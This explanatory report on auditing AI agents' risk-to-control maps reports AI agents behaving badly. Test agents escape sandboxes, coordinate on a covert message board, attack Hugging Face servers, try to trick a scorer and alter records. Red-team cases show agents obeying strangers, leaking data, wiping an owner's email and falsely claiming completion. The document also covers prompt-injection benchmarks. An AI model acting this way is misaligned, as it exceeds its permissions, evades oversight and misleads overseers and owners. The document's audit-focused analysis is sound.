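Singapore's government has published two lists for agents that match each risk to controls. The Infocomm Media Development Authority's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI was the first national guidance of this kind. *IMDA / Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, a restructured edition of version 1.5 (June 2026) by the company LatticeFlow AI, gives 18 risks and 94 controls. The 94 is probably the number of risk-control pairs, since the same control often appears under several risks. The first 14 risks list 77 controls, of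 which only 42 are distinct.

A company working through this list would probably have noticed the price emails. The list has eight controls for leaks of sensitive data, including trade secrets, and one is to keep such data away from the agent where feasible. The purchasing agent needs a supplier's prices to check that supplier's invoice, but it doesn't need other suppliers' prices at the same time. If the company's software gave the agent one supplier's prices per task and cleared its memory between tasks, the agent would have no rival's prices to send.

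The list also shows how many risks can depend on a single control. Human approval appears under six of the 14 risks, including the risk that the agent's speed and volume overwhelm the people overseeing it. The control covers irreversible actions, such as payments. Read literally, it would require staff to approve all 10,000 invoices a month. At two minutes each, that would take 333 hours, or about two full-time jobs, and would defeat much of the purpose of having the agent. The guidance also advises companies to match the level of approval to the risk rather than review everything, so the purchasing company's threshold of 5,000 dollars seems a fair interpretation. But approval then doesn't address errors on invoices below the threshold, so the map should not list it as a control for those errors.

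The Agentic Risk and Capability Framework from GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, is more detailed. LatticeFlow AI's *GovTech / Agentic Risk & Capability Framework* gives 46 risks and 108 controls for the December 2025 version. GovTech groups risks by whether they come from a component, such as a language model from an untrusted source, from the system's design, or from what the agent can do. This makes the map easier to update. The company can let the purchasing agent negotiate discounts, for example, and look up the risks of that new capability without redoing the whole map.

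Some of GovTech's controls are also specific enough to test. One is to give each access token the narrowest permission it needs, such as reading the inventory rather than administering it, and to search periodically for excess permissions. An auditor who did this for the purchasing agent would have found that it could change bank details. But this framework, too, relies on some controls for several risks. It lists both human approval and the logging of all the model's inputs and outputs under untrusted models, models that don't follow their instructions and models that aren't capable enough.

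LatticeFlow AI has left space in both editions for concrete tests that each control could pass or fail, but has not yet linked any. The Infocomm Media Development Authority's list includes testing as a control and recommends attempting forbidden actions to confirm that the restrictions hold. LatticeFlow AI still has to turn that advice into specific tests, such as attempting the payment of 5,001 dollars.

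US government guidance on controls for agents is further behind. NIST plans to publish "overlays", each of which adapts selected controls from its security catalogue, SP 800-53, to one kind of system. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* includes overlays for single agents and for groups of agents, but both were still proposals on 20 October 2026. Its title changed that month after an executive order replaced the term "artificial intelligence". NIST had hoped to issue the first overlay for comment early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025, but the only overlay text it has released is an annotated outline for predictive AI.

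### Generating the map by rule

A program can also produce part of the map from a description of the agent. Dutta and Moharir (2026) built one called AgentRiskBOM, named after the software bill of materials, which lists the components in a piece of software. That list might show that the purchasing agent contains an email library, but not whether the agent may send email without approval. An AgentRiskBOM file therefore records the agent's tools, permissions, autonomy, memory, credentials, approval steps and logs.

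Fixed rules map these entries to types of control. For an agent with high autonomy and powerful tools, the program calls for the least access the agent needs, human approval, an emergency stop and tamper-resistant logs. For an agent that keeps sensitive data in persistent memory, it calls for retention limits, retrieval logs, redaction and access control. For an agent that communicates with outsiders, it calls for approval before sending and a list of permitted domains.

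The last rule would fill the empty row for price emails, but only one of its two controls could help. A list of permitted domains wouldn't stop the agent from sending one supplier's prices to the other, because the agent has to write to both and both domains would be on the list. Approval before sending could work if the approver knew whose prices were in the message, but staff would then have to read all the agent's emails. The program can identify a type of control that suits agents in general, but somebody still has to check the control's design against the scenario.

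Dutta and Moharir described 13 open-source agents in the AgentRiskBOM format, including AutoGPT and OpenHands. Some write code, some answer questions from retrieved documents, and others consist of several agents working together. Dutta and Moharir wrote 52 risk scenarios in 14 categories, such as credential misuse and missing approval. For each category that applied to an agent, they checked whether the file contained the information a reviewer would need to notice the risk. AgentRiskBOM files contained it for 100 percent of the categories, compared with 10.5 percent for ordinary software lists and 20.9 percent for lists of AI components.

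Dutta and Moharir chose both the categories and the fields, so the 100 percent shows that the format fits their list of risks but not that the list is complete. The comparison with older formats is more informative, because a company that relied on an ordinary software list would have almost no record of what its agent may do.

In another test, Dutta and Moharir made 33 changes to the files, such as adding a tool, removing an approval step or turning off logging. The program detected every change and identified its type. But it compares only what the files declare, so if an engineer widened the purchasing agent's database permissions without updating the file, the program would not detect the change. Dutta and Moharir acknowledge that the method depends on accurate declarations. An auditor should check the file against the actual permissions in the bank and database before relying on it.

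The program also gives each agent a risk score. To check the scores, Dutta and Moharir scored the agents again with a different formula. The two rankings were fairly similar (correlation 0.73), but labels such as "Moderate" or "High" matched only 46 percent of the time. Seven of the 13 agents combined high autonomy with powerful tools, yet the main formula put only one in the "High" band. The scores may help a company decide which agent to review first, but a label of "Moderate" is poor evidence that an agent needs no further attention.

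The auditability scores, which run from 0 to 100, matter more for an auditor. They reflect what the agent logs, how long the logs last, whether anyone could alter them, and whether changes to prompts and tools are recorded. Coding agents had the highest average, at 34.6, and agents that answer from retrieved documents had the lowest, at 21.0. With scores this low, investigators often couldn't reconstruct an incident reliably. Companies can add their own logging when they deploy an open-source agent, so the scores don't prove that agents in use are this hard to audit. But they do show why an auditor has to treat a generated map as a list of controls that ought to exist, and find out which of them do. The program may call for tamper-resistant logs on an agent that keeps almost no logs.

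### The argument from a complete map

Suppose the purchasing company fills every row, tests every control and tells its auditor that every listed risk has a working control, so the agent is adequately controlled. Written out in full, the argument needs five premises:

1. The list contains every risk that matters.
2. Each listed risk has a control with an effective design.
3. Each control also operated effectively throughout the period.
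4. The controls don't tend to fail together, and the risks that remain are small in total.
5. Neither the agent nor its surroundings have changed enough to make the map out of date.

The company's evidence concerns the design and operation of the controls. It has simply assumed a complete list, independent controls and a stable system.

A company can't list every action an agent might take, because, as Ghosh and colleagues write, an agent may take a "non-predefined and indefinite set of actions". But it can list outcomes. The purchasing agent could overpay a supplier in countless ways, but every payment goes through the bank, so the bank's limit caps the size of each one, even if the agent overpays in a way nobody anticipated. This works well when all the harm has to pass through one point. It works less well for confidential prices, which could leak through an email, a comment on an order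 or the name of an attached file, because the company has to think of each route in order to guard it.

A map of risks to controls can make a system look much safer than it is if the controls tend to fail together. Suppose the payment rule misses 5 percent of forged invoices and the nightly report misses 5 percent of the false payments that get through. If the two fail independently, one forged invoice in 400 gets past both. But if one forged invoice in 50 comes with a false entry in the supplier file that defeats both controls, at least one in 50 gets through, eight times as many. Testing each control separately with ordinary forgeries would not reveal this. Ghosh and colleagues describe a related problem, in which a fault in one component gets worse as it spreads through an agent's system. They recommend assessing the system's risk by how its components' risks combine.

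A company that judges adequacy only row by row will miss the combined risk, even when the risks are independent. If a map has 20 rows and each leaves a 2 percent chance of a serious loss in a year, a manager might reasonably accept every row. Yet the chance of at least one serious loss is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 percent.

The map also describes the agent as it was at the last review. If the company let the agent negotiate discounts, the agent would have a reason to mention rivals' prices, and the estimate for price emails would be too low even if no control had changed. LatticeFlow AI lists events that should prompt a review under Singapore's guidance, including model updates, changes to tools and a move into a new area of work. A company that follows this advice has a good case that its map is current, provided someone tells the map's owner when the developer replaces the model.

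A defender of mapping could reply that careful people don't draw the conclusion being criticized. Dutta and Moharir say that AgentRiskBOM is not a safety certificate and that it gives reviewers something concrete to inspect. This seems right. By making its map, the purchasing company discovered three problems before losing any money: an unguarded route for confidential prices, an untested check on deliveries and an agent that could edit the file on which two controls depend. It didn't need a complete list to find them.

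The reply is a good reason to make a map, but it doesn't support the claim that the agent is adequately controlled. It also holds only if the company leaves a cell empty when it has no control to put there. If managers must show the board a table with no empty cells, somebody will probably write "staff training" beside the price emails, and the auditor will lose the clearest sign that nobody has dealt with that risk.

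## Behaviour that the risk map did not foresee

Suppose the purchasing company runs several copies of its agent. One copy can't match all the items on an invoice, so it leaves a comment on the order asking for help. Another copy reads the comment while working on a different invoice and replies that paying for only the matching items clears the invoice from the queue. Within a week every copy is doing this, and the company has underpaid hundreds of suppliers. Each copy had permission to write comments and make payments, and the company's risk map has no row for copies teaching each other shortcuts.

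Unmapped behaviour is an action or pattern of actions that no entry in the risk-to-control map describes closely enough for anyone to have designed a control against it. After a loss, people can easily confuse it with three more ordinary situations. The company may have listed the risk but never built a control, as with the emails that reveal one supplier's prices to another. It may have had a control that failed, for example because an engineer switched off the check for duplicate invoices. Or a manager may have knowingly accepted the risk, as when the head of accounts signs a note saying that six duplicates a month cost less than a better check.

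How a company should respond depends on whether its risk map included the behaviour. If it did, the company can fix a broken check or build a missing one and leave the rest of the map alone. If it had accepted the risk, it may only need to reconsider that decision. Behaviour missing from the map is more worrying for an auditor, because whatever led the company to miss it has probably led it to miss other things too. In this case, the people who wrote the map may have pictured only a single copy of the agent.

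To classify an event, an auditor can give the risk map as it stood the day before to someone who hasn't heard what happened. That person reads a short description of the event, then tries to pick the row it belongs to and explain what the control in that row should have done. If they can do both, a control failed. If the row has no control, the auditor looks for a manager's signature. If they can't find a row, the behaviour was unmapped. The auditor needs the old version because people who know how an event ended tend to think that an old entry covered it.

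A manager who signs off on a risk accepts only the risk they knew about. If a dishonest supplier notices the weakness and the number of duplicates rises from 100 a month to 600, the agent will pay about 36 of them, and the monthly loss will rise from 4,800 dollars to 28,800, an increase the head of accounts never accepted.

### Whether a broad entry already covers everything

A company could object that its risk map covers everything its agent does, because its risk register has an entry for "unauthorised access" or "agent acts outside its instructions". The short payments would come under the second entry.

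But these headings name outcomes, and a control needs something specific to act on, such as a login, a message or a payment. The auditor can ask which control is listed beside each heading and what it would have done on the day the copies began to exchange comments. A quarterly review of access rights, for example, would have found nothing wrong, because every copy was allowed to write comments.

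The objection is right when a control acts on the outcome itself, as the bank's payment limit does. A broad entry in the risk map therefore covers only the behaviour that its control can stop, which may be very little for "unauthorised access".

An auditor can also make the opposite mistake and treat an event as unforeseen when the risk map already covers it. Any event looks new if it is described in enough detail, but a detail matters only if it would change the control. For example, the rule that pays only accounts in the supplier file works against a forged invoice from a garden furniture supplier as it does against any other forgery, even though the map has no row for that specific case.

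### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. According to its technical report, OpenAI ran the test in sandboxes, which are closed-off computing environments, and switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The agents had no direct internet access but could get software packages from a shared internal service.

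In May, during training, agents that couldn't get a file they needed began leaving notes for other agents in the package service, and the notes grew into a message board. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the board and saw agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to. On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator access to the package service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to the test and worked out that agents were using the service to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

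The activity continued until it overloaded the service on 4 July. OpenAI then took the affected system offline, fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

The next day, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, and some of them set up a new message board. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), of the AI safety research organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices and reconstructed what followed in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

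Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. According to OpenAI, 198 of the test's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them, whereas OpenAI's report puts more weight on their search for solutions to the tasks. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents four days later.

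### Which parts of the incident OpenAI had mapped

OpenAI's report describes the risks that its network controls were meant to address. They included unauthorised outbound traffic, prohibited destinations and too little visibility into what a model did on the network. That description is weaker evidence than a risk register dated before the event would be. Wijk and colleagues had also agreed to leave the effectiveness of the safeguards out of their investigation, so most of what outsiders know about the controls comes from OpenAI. With that caution, the main elements fit the four classes roughly as follows:

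| Element | Closest class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agents reached the internet | Listed risk whose control failed | The network controls existed to prevent this |
| OpenAI ran the test with some safeguards off | Listed risk knowingly accepted | It wanted to measure full ability and relied on the sandbox |
| Agents worked for days on tasks that may be impossible | Listed risk without a control | The test's creators had warned about such tasks |
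| Separate agents shared their work on a message board | Unmapped behaviour | The stated purposes of the controls don't include it |
| Staff let the run continue after the June alert | Listed risk whose control failed | The alarm worked, but the response didn't stop the activity |

The message board is the hardest case to classify. OpenAI wanted the agents isolated from one another but seems to have had no control against this way of communicating. OpenAI reports that the agents built the original board with access it had given them, without exploiting any vulnerability. If OpenAI's register listed communication between agents, the board would be a listed risk without a control rather than a failed control.

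By 27 June the responders knew about the board, but OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response weren't aware of it, or of its significance, when the company made its repairs in early July. The company had found a compromised server and fixed it as a familiar security problem. The agents had a new board running a day after the tests resumed. If a company classifies unforeseen behaviour under the closest risk already on its map, it will probably repair the control for that risk and leave the behaviour unaddressed. Even after July, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company at first understood the break-in "primarily as a security issue". It concluded only later that the models had resorted to unintended strategies because their tasks were hard.

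The decision of 27 June is more accurately described as a failure of a corrective control than as an accepted risk. Trained people looked at the activity and let it go on, but a risk is accepted only when someone with authority over it understands what they are accepting, and the leaders with that authority didn't know about the message board. The control was badly designed if OpenAI had no rule about which alerts must stop a run, or didn't operate effectively if there was such a rule and the staff didn't follow it.

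OpenAI's decision to switch off safeguards is a much clearer case of acceptance, because it gave a sensible reason. A test of what a model can do is not very informative if a filter blocks the model's attempts. But the decision was reasonable only while the sandbox held. After the incident, OpenAI found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software from its public products. So the accepted risk was large, and it depended on a control in another row of the map. An auditor who reads a note accepting a risk should check which controls the manager relied on.

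The attack doesn't need a separate row, because network controls that held would have stopped 700 coordinated agents as surely as one. But the coordination made those controls harder to rely on. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents together achieved things that even very long-lived agents of similar ability probably couldn't have achieved alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack gathered pace quickly joined in. A company that had tested its controls only against single agents would have overestimated their strength, even if every test was sound, so unmapped behaviour can weaken the evidence for rows that looked complete.

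People also disagree about whether the incident was foreseeable. OpenAI's report attributes it to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company in November 2026 and called the attack "the predictable result" of a culture that puts growth before safety, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. No court has ruled on his allegations. The classification doesn't settle this dispute, because a behaviour can be missing from a risk map and still be foreseeable. A message board run by agents in a package service would have been hard to predict in early May, but by July OpenAI's own staff had seen one at least twice.

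### Other tests that reached real organisations

OpenAI wasn't the only developer with this problem. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, Anthropic and Meta said in the following weeks that their models had hacked real systems during pre-release tests. In each case, an auditor would want to know whether the company had failed to map the agent's behaviour or the test environment.

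An engineer might test a purchasing agent on fake invoices without noticing that the test copy still has credentials for the company's real bank account. The agent pays the invoices, as it should, but with real money. The risk map covered paying invoices but omitted the test copy's connection to the bank. To identify such cases, an auditor can check whether the same action would have been harmless if the environment had matched the company's description.

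Anthropic's case looks like a gap of this kind. Anadolu Agency (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, reported that the evaluations were misconfigured. If a developer tells a model to break into a practice target and the exercise is connected to real organisations by mistake, only the connection is unexpected. But if the model noticed it had left the exercise and carried on, the map should cover that behaviour too. In Meta's case, Axios reports only that a model entered a real system, which is compatible with either explanation.

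In the Hugging Face incident, the environment had a way out that OpenAI didn't know about, but the agents' conduct would have been a problem even in a perfect sandbox. Wijk and colleagues found that the instructions clearly limited each agent to one specified vulnerability, and that the agents put enormous effort into getting around that limit.

A later episode at OpenAI is easier to classify, because after July nobody there could have called a sandbox escape an unmapped risk. California's complaint, as described in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, alleges that on 20 September an agent left its sandbox during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI allegedly detected this within minutes, but no automatic control stopped the run, which continued for another two hours until human reviewers intervened. If the allegation is true,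 OpenAI could detect a risk it had already listed but had no working control to stop it, much as in June.

### Hazard analysis

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have long dealt with accidents in which no single part breaks. Some of their methods start from how the parts of a system control one another, so they can reveal risks that nobody had listed. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues from the University of Oxford, SaferAI and elsewhere applied three such methods to a coding agent that an AI developer uses internally. They modelled a generic developer from public documents and assumed that it already had sandboxes, automated monitoring and human review of the agent's code.

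In Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), an analyst reads a description of how an organisation is supposed to run and checks whether each control action is assigned to somebody who has the information needed to perform it. Carlucci and colleagues applied STECA to developers' published safety frameworks, other public documents and legislation, and found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. The public documents named nobody to carry out four control actions, including pausing or restricting a model and reporting incidents. The documents named someone who could expand a model's use before an audit was complete, but nobody who could reduce it again. Companies may well have assigned these jobs internally, so an auditor should ask about each gap.

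Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from a diagram of who controls what. For each control action, the analyst works out when it would be unsafe and what could cause that. One example in the study is an order to shut down the agent that arrives after the agent has already done harm. The order might have been late without any part being broken, because the alert waited in a queue or staff needed approval to act. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code* reports that OpenAI's monitor covers about 99.9 percent of its internal coding traffic but delivers its reviews about 30 minutes late. With the same delay, the purchasing agent could pay seven more invoices, worth up to 35,000 dollars, before anyone knew that something was wrong.

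With the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, or FRAM, the analyst assumes that every control works as designed and asks how ordinary variation could still add up to a loss. Carlucci and colleagues found four patterns:

- Controls drift together. Staff grant exceptions, delete alerts that never found anything and keep the same number of reviewers as the work grows.
- A new model arrives overnight, while the monitor is still tuned to the old one.
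- The agent's own code and tests gradually become the standard that people use to judge its later work.
- Reviewers read the agent's explanation before or alongside its code and end up checking whether the code fits the explanation.

The drift is easy to underestimate because each safeguard's owner sees only that their own safeguard has got a little worse. Suppose a company has four independent safeguards and each misses 5 percent of the dangerous actions that reach it. One dangerous action in 160,000 gets past all four. If convenience and time pressure raise each miss rate to 10 percent, one in 10,000 gets through, 16 times as many. Carlucci and colleagues recommend that developers give auditors figures collected over time, such as how long staff take to act on an alert and the number and age of exceptions to the sandbox rules. An auditor could ask the purchasing company for similar figures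 without doing a full hazard analysis.

The study has no data from inside a company, so it can't show that any of these patterns occurs. Carlucci and colleagues say that other analysts would plausibly draw the system differently and find different hazards. They don't rank their findings, because the public record doesn't support estimates of likelihood or severity. They also had no list of known hazards, so they couldn't check how many the methods had missed.

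This analysis probably would not have found the message board. Its diagrams show one coding agent, with lines to the developer, the code and the monitor, but no line from one agent to another. An analyst who thought of drawing that line would probably have seen the risk, but the idea would have come from the analyst rather than the method. FRAM also assumes that people and systems are doing their best in imperfect conditions. That assumption did not hold for the agents in July, since many of them looked for ways to deceive the scorer and some altered parts of their own records. The methods seem better at finding slow responses and missing owners, which also contributed to the incident.

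### Open-ended exploration

Another way to find unmapped behaviour is to let people try whatever they like. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, gave six agents their own email accounts, file storage and virtual machines, and connected them to the chat service Discord. The agents could run commands on their machines and edit their own instructions. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers used, tricked and tried to break the agents. Shapira and colleagues wanted to find "unknown unknowns" and describe eleven cases in which something went wrong.

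In one case, a researcher who wasn't the agent's owner told it a made-up password, asked it to keep the password secret and then asked it to delete the email containing the password. The agent had no tool for deleting emails. After the researcher pressed it and twice approved a drastic solution, it wiped its local email setup, which the owner then had to reinstall. The agent reported that it had deleted the secret, but the email was still in the mailbox on the provider's website. A risk register is unlikely to list an agent destroying its owner's email setup to protect a stranger's secret, but a control over the outcome, such as a rule that only the owner can approve a reset, could still have helped.

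Another agent refused to give a stranger the Social Security number in one of its owner's emails. When the stranger asked for the whole email instead, the agent sent it without redacting the number or the bank details. An auditor who tested only the direct request would have recorded a working safeguard against "disclosure of personal data". Test coverage therefore depends on the different ways each harm can occur, as well as the categories of harm on the risk map.

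In other cases, agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, and one agent gave a researcher a list of 124 emails. Agents also passed unsafe practices to one another and claimed to have finished tasks they hadn't. Shapira and colleagues also report five failed attempts, including one in which an agent refused to help forge an email's sender.

As with any red-team exercise, the results show that the failures can happen but not how often, and the count of eleven doesn't by itself indicate how many other kinds of failure went unseen. The set-up was also unusually permissive, with no restrictions on the agents' tools and full administrator rights for some agents, and the software was at an early stage. Several of the eleven cases might be impossible in a company's system with tighter permissions.

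This kind of exploration can also miss a lot. People started most of the agents' actions, and the agents rarely pursued goals on their own even when told to. The message board at OpenAI appeared when thousands of agents worked for days on tasks that many of them couldn't complete. Twenty people chatting with six agents would probably not have produced it. To look for that behaviour in the purchasing agent, a tester would have to run many copies at once on a realistic backlog that included some invoices nobody could match, and leave the copies alone for a few days.

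### Near misses

OpenAI's warning signs in May and June suggest that auditors could find unmapped behaviour with less work by examining what the agents have already done. An auditor can take a sample of the alerts that staff closed without further action and try to match each one to a row in the risk map. The purchasing company could begin with any reports from its nightly monitor that nobody followed up. Most will probably be known problems or false alarms. Any that fit no row may be unmapped behaviour, even if they caused no loss.

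This method depends on what the monitors can detect. OpenAI's alert of 19 July concerned activity in its own systems, and the company connected it with Hugging Face only the next day, when it found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had left behind. By then the attack had been over for a week, and Hugging Face had already announced it. An auditor should therefore also ask for complaints and incident reports from outside, such as suppliers' letters about short payments, which may describe agent actions that no alert recorded.

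## Test coverage and what clean test results show

A company may report that its tests "cover 100 percent of the risk register" and that its agent passed them all. An auditor has to examine these two claims separately. Test coverage is the share of a stated set that the tests exercised, so the auditor can't interpret the percentage until the company names the set. Clean results are good evidence against frequent failures but much weaker evidence against rare ones, so an agent that passes every test can still fail in real use.

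### Five kinds of coverage

Suppose the purchasing company has filled the gaps in its risk map. Its software now gives the agent only one supplier's prices per task, and its engineers have written tests for all six listed risks. The tests take 500 runs of the agent. Their coverage depends on what the company counts:

| Set | Size | Exercised in the 500 runs | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed risks | 6 | 6 | 100% |
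| Controls | 6 | 5 | 83% |
| Tool permissions | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| Situations | 120 | 18 | 15% |
| Sequences of six actions | 64 million | 500 at most | Below 0.001% |

The tests missed one control, the nightly report of payments to unknown accounts. In every test with a forged invoice, the payment software blocked the payment, so the report had nothing to list. To test the report, the engineers would have to switch off the payment software in a test environment or plant a false payment. The same problem arises whenever a control checks only what an earlier one lets through.

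The agent's credentials permit 20 kinds of action, but the tests gave it reason to use only eight. The other 12 may include changing a supplier's bank details. An engineer can test such a permission directly by instructing the agent to use it and checking whether the database blocks the action.

To count situations, the company sorted invoices by format (four kinds), by how well they match the order (three), by currency (five) and by whether the supplier is new (two). This gives 120 combinations, of which the tests included 18, or 15 percent. That figure may understate coverage, because those 18 combinations could account for 90 percent of real invoices. An auditor should ask for both percentages. Even 90 percent coverage would leave 1,000 invoices a month in situations that nobody tested.

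The agent's 20 actions can form 64 million sequences of six, which is too many to test, and most of them make no sense. But the agent could leak a supplier's prices in two actions, by reading a price list and then emailing a competitor. There are only 400 ordered pairs, so a tester could read through them all, mark the dangerous ones and write a test for each.

All five percentages are also meaningful only if somebody checked the results. If the engineers send the agent a forged invoice and never check whether it paid, they learn nothing about the risk, but it still counts as covered.

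### What the public benchmarks cover

Companies can also use benchmarks, which are published sets of test tasks. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) compares 40 that appeared between April 2023 and March 2026. The first author recorded whether each benchmark targeted, touched on or left out each of ten categories of risk. Three language models then checked the entries and suggested no change to 99.1 percent of them. The researchers warn that this figure probably overstates how reliable the entries are, because the models were reviewing existing answers and may have anchored on them.

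Nine benchmarks target the risks of several agents interacting, and seven target attacks on an agent's memory. No benchmark mainly targets robustness, although seven cover it in part. Robustness here includes whether an agent treats equivalent inputs alike, whether it acts on invented information and whether an early error grows over later steps. These are probably the most ordinary ways the purchasing agent could fail.

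Tests can also be narrow in well-covered categories. Of the 40 benchmarks, 34 use a simple sandbox and 26 give the agent only limited tools. Twenty-four measure safety but not useful work, so an agent that refused every task would look perfectly safe on them. All nine benchmarks for groups of agents use sandboxes and limited tools. None tests coordination that emerges over a long period in a working system, which is roughly what happened among OpenAI's agents in July.

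Li, Fung and colleagues also ran 12 models on four of the benchmarks and compared the safety rankings. They found no evidence of agreement: Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical and close to 0 when they have nothing in common, was 0.10. For example, Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on a benchmark of harmful requests and the safest on AgentDojo, which tests whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in its data.

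Rankings may differ simply because the benchmarks measure different risks. A model can be good at refusing to help criminals and bad at ignoring hidden instructions. But two of the four benchmarks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent, both test hidden instructions, so their disagreement is more troubling. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed none of the hidden instructions in 50 InjecAgent cases and all of them in AgentDojo. A company could therefore report a perfect score on this risk for an agent that fails every case in another test of it.

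However, an auditor should be cautious about the score of 100 percent. The researchers consider it a real weakness, partly because models ranked similarly across four of AgentDojo's five settings. But a scoring error that affected every setting would have produced the same consistency, so someone should read a sample of the transcripts before relying on either result.

Ma, Du and colleagues (2026), in *ASEval*, tested a wider range of attacks on a single agent program. They used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run commands and edit files on its user's computer, and connected it to 11 language models in turn. Their test suite has 2,254 cases, of which 742 are harmless tasks and 1,512 contain an attack. It divides security failures into three classes with 20 subcategories:

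- The agent breaches a boundary, for example by leaving its sandbox or gaining extra privileges.
- The agent corrupts something that lasts, such as its memory, its settings or its installed add-ons.
- The agent performs a harmful operation with tools it is allowed to use, such as deleting files or sending out confidential data.

Another language model judged each case from the full record of what the agent did, rather than from its final answer. This matters because an agent can refuse a request in words and carry it out anyway. The agents failed 22.9 percent of cases at least once in three runs under attack techniques developed for chatbots, and 47.4 percent under techniques designed for agents. They completed most of the harmless tasks, so broken test environments don't explain the failures.

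These rates don't transfer directly to the purchasing agent. Attacks spread over several turns of a conversation succeeded in 51.3 percent of cases, and attacks in a single file or tool result in 13.6 percent. A forged invoice resembles a single-file attack, but an email exchange between a forger and the agent is closer to an attack spread over several turns.

### When one test is enough

Software engineers call a rule for how much testing is enough an adequacy standard. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) concludes that "no widely accepted adequacy standard exists for agent testing". For ordinary software, a common measure is statement coverage, the share of the program's instructions that the tests executed. This measure is nearly useless for a language model, which runs much the same code on every invoice and would reach almost full coverage after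 one. According to the paper, agent developers rely instead on their own judgment about edge cases, samples of past runs and acceptable failure rates.

Auditors often need to test an ordinary automated control only once. If a bank rejects a payment of 5,001 dollars because the limit is 5,000, it will reject the same payment tomorrow and a payment of 9,000 dollars to a different supplier. Unless somebody changes the limit, a second test would add very little.

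This reasoning works only if the same input always leads to the same action and the auditor knows which features of the input matter. An agent may meet neither condition. If the purchasing agent wrongly pays a particular invoice one time in ten, a single test with that invoice has a 90 percent chance of missing the problem. And if the agent handles one invoice correctly, the auditor can't assume it will do the same for an invoice with a different layout.

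Ma and colleagues ran every attack three times to measure how much the results vary. With the attacks designed for agents, 47.4 percent of cases led to a failure at least once, but only 21.8 percent did so all three times. Their figures imply that a single run would have found failures in about 34 percent of cases, missing more than a quarter of the failing cases found in three runs. For the safest agent, which used GPT-5.4, a single run would have missed about half. Single runs therefore miss a larger share of failures in safe agents, because those agents' failures tend to be intermittent.

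Testing an agent 300 times on the same invoice shows how consistently it handles that invoice, but not how often it fails across all its work. To estimate the overall failure rate, an auditor should normally test the agent on a random sample of different invoices and repeat only the important or suspicious ones.

### What a series of clean runs rules out

Suppose the agent fails on a proportion p of invoices, and the auditor tests n invoices chosen independently. Each has a chance of 1 − p of going well, so the chance that all n go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditor then asks how high p could be before such a clean result would be surprising. By convention, "surprising" means a chance below 5 percent, so the auditor solves

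(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When n is large, this is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This approximation is called the rule of three. The table applies the exact formula to an agent that handles 10,000 invoices a month.

| Clean runs | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Bad invoices a month at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 9,500 |
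| 25 | 11.3% | 1,130 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The second row may concern auditors who are used to samples of 25, because an agent that paid 1,130 invoices wrongly every month would still have a 5 percent chance of passing a test of that size. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs, or three months of the company's invoices.

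If the true failure rate were 1 percent or more, a series of 300 clean runs would happen at most about one time in 20. The 1 percent bound is an upper limit, not an estimate, and the true rate may well be zero. The result does not necessarily mean there is a 95 percent chance that the rate is below 1 percent, since that probability depends on what the auditor believed before the test.

For rare and expensive failures, testing is a poor substitute for a control that doesn't depend on the agent. A company would need 30,000 clean runs to show that its agent asks the bank for an oversized payment less than once in 10,000 invoices. It would need only one test and a letter from the bank to show that the bank would reject such a payment.

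Two common habits make the bound invalid. The first is creating many tests from a few templates. If engineers write 30 invoices and make ten slightly different copies of each, they have 300 tests, but the agent may treat all ten copies alike. In the worst case, the company has only 30 independent runs, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 9.5 percent.

The second is to start again after a failure. An agent that fails on 1 percent of invoices has about a 5 percent chance of passing 300 in a row. If the engineers run up to 20 series, discarding each one that fails, their chance of getting a clean one is about 63 percent. They may have a good reason to restart, since a repaired agent needs a new test. But an auditor should ask how many earlier series there were and what changed between them.

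### Estimating what the tests have not yet shown

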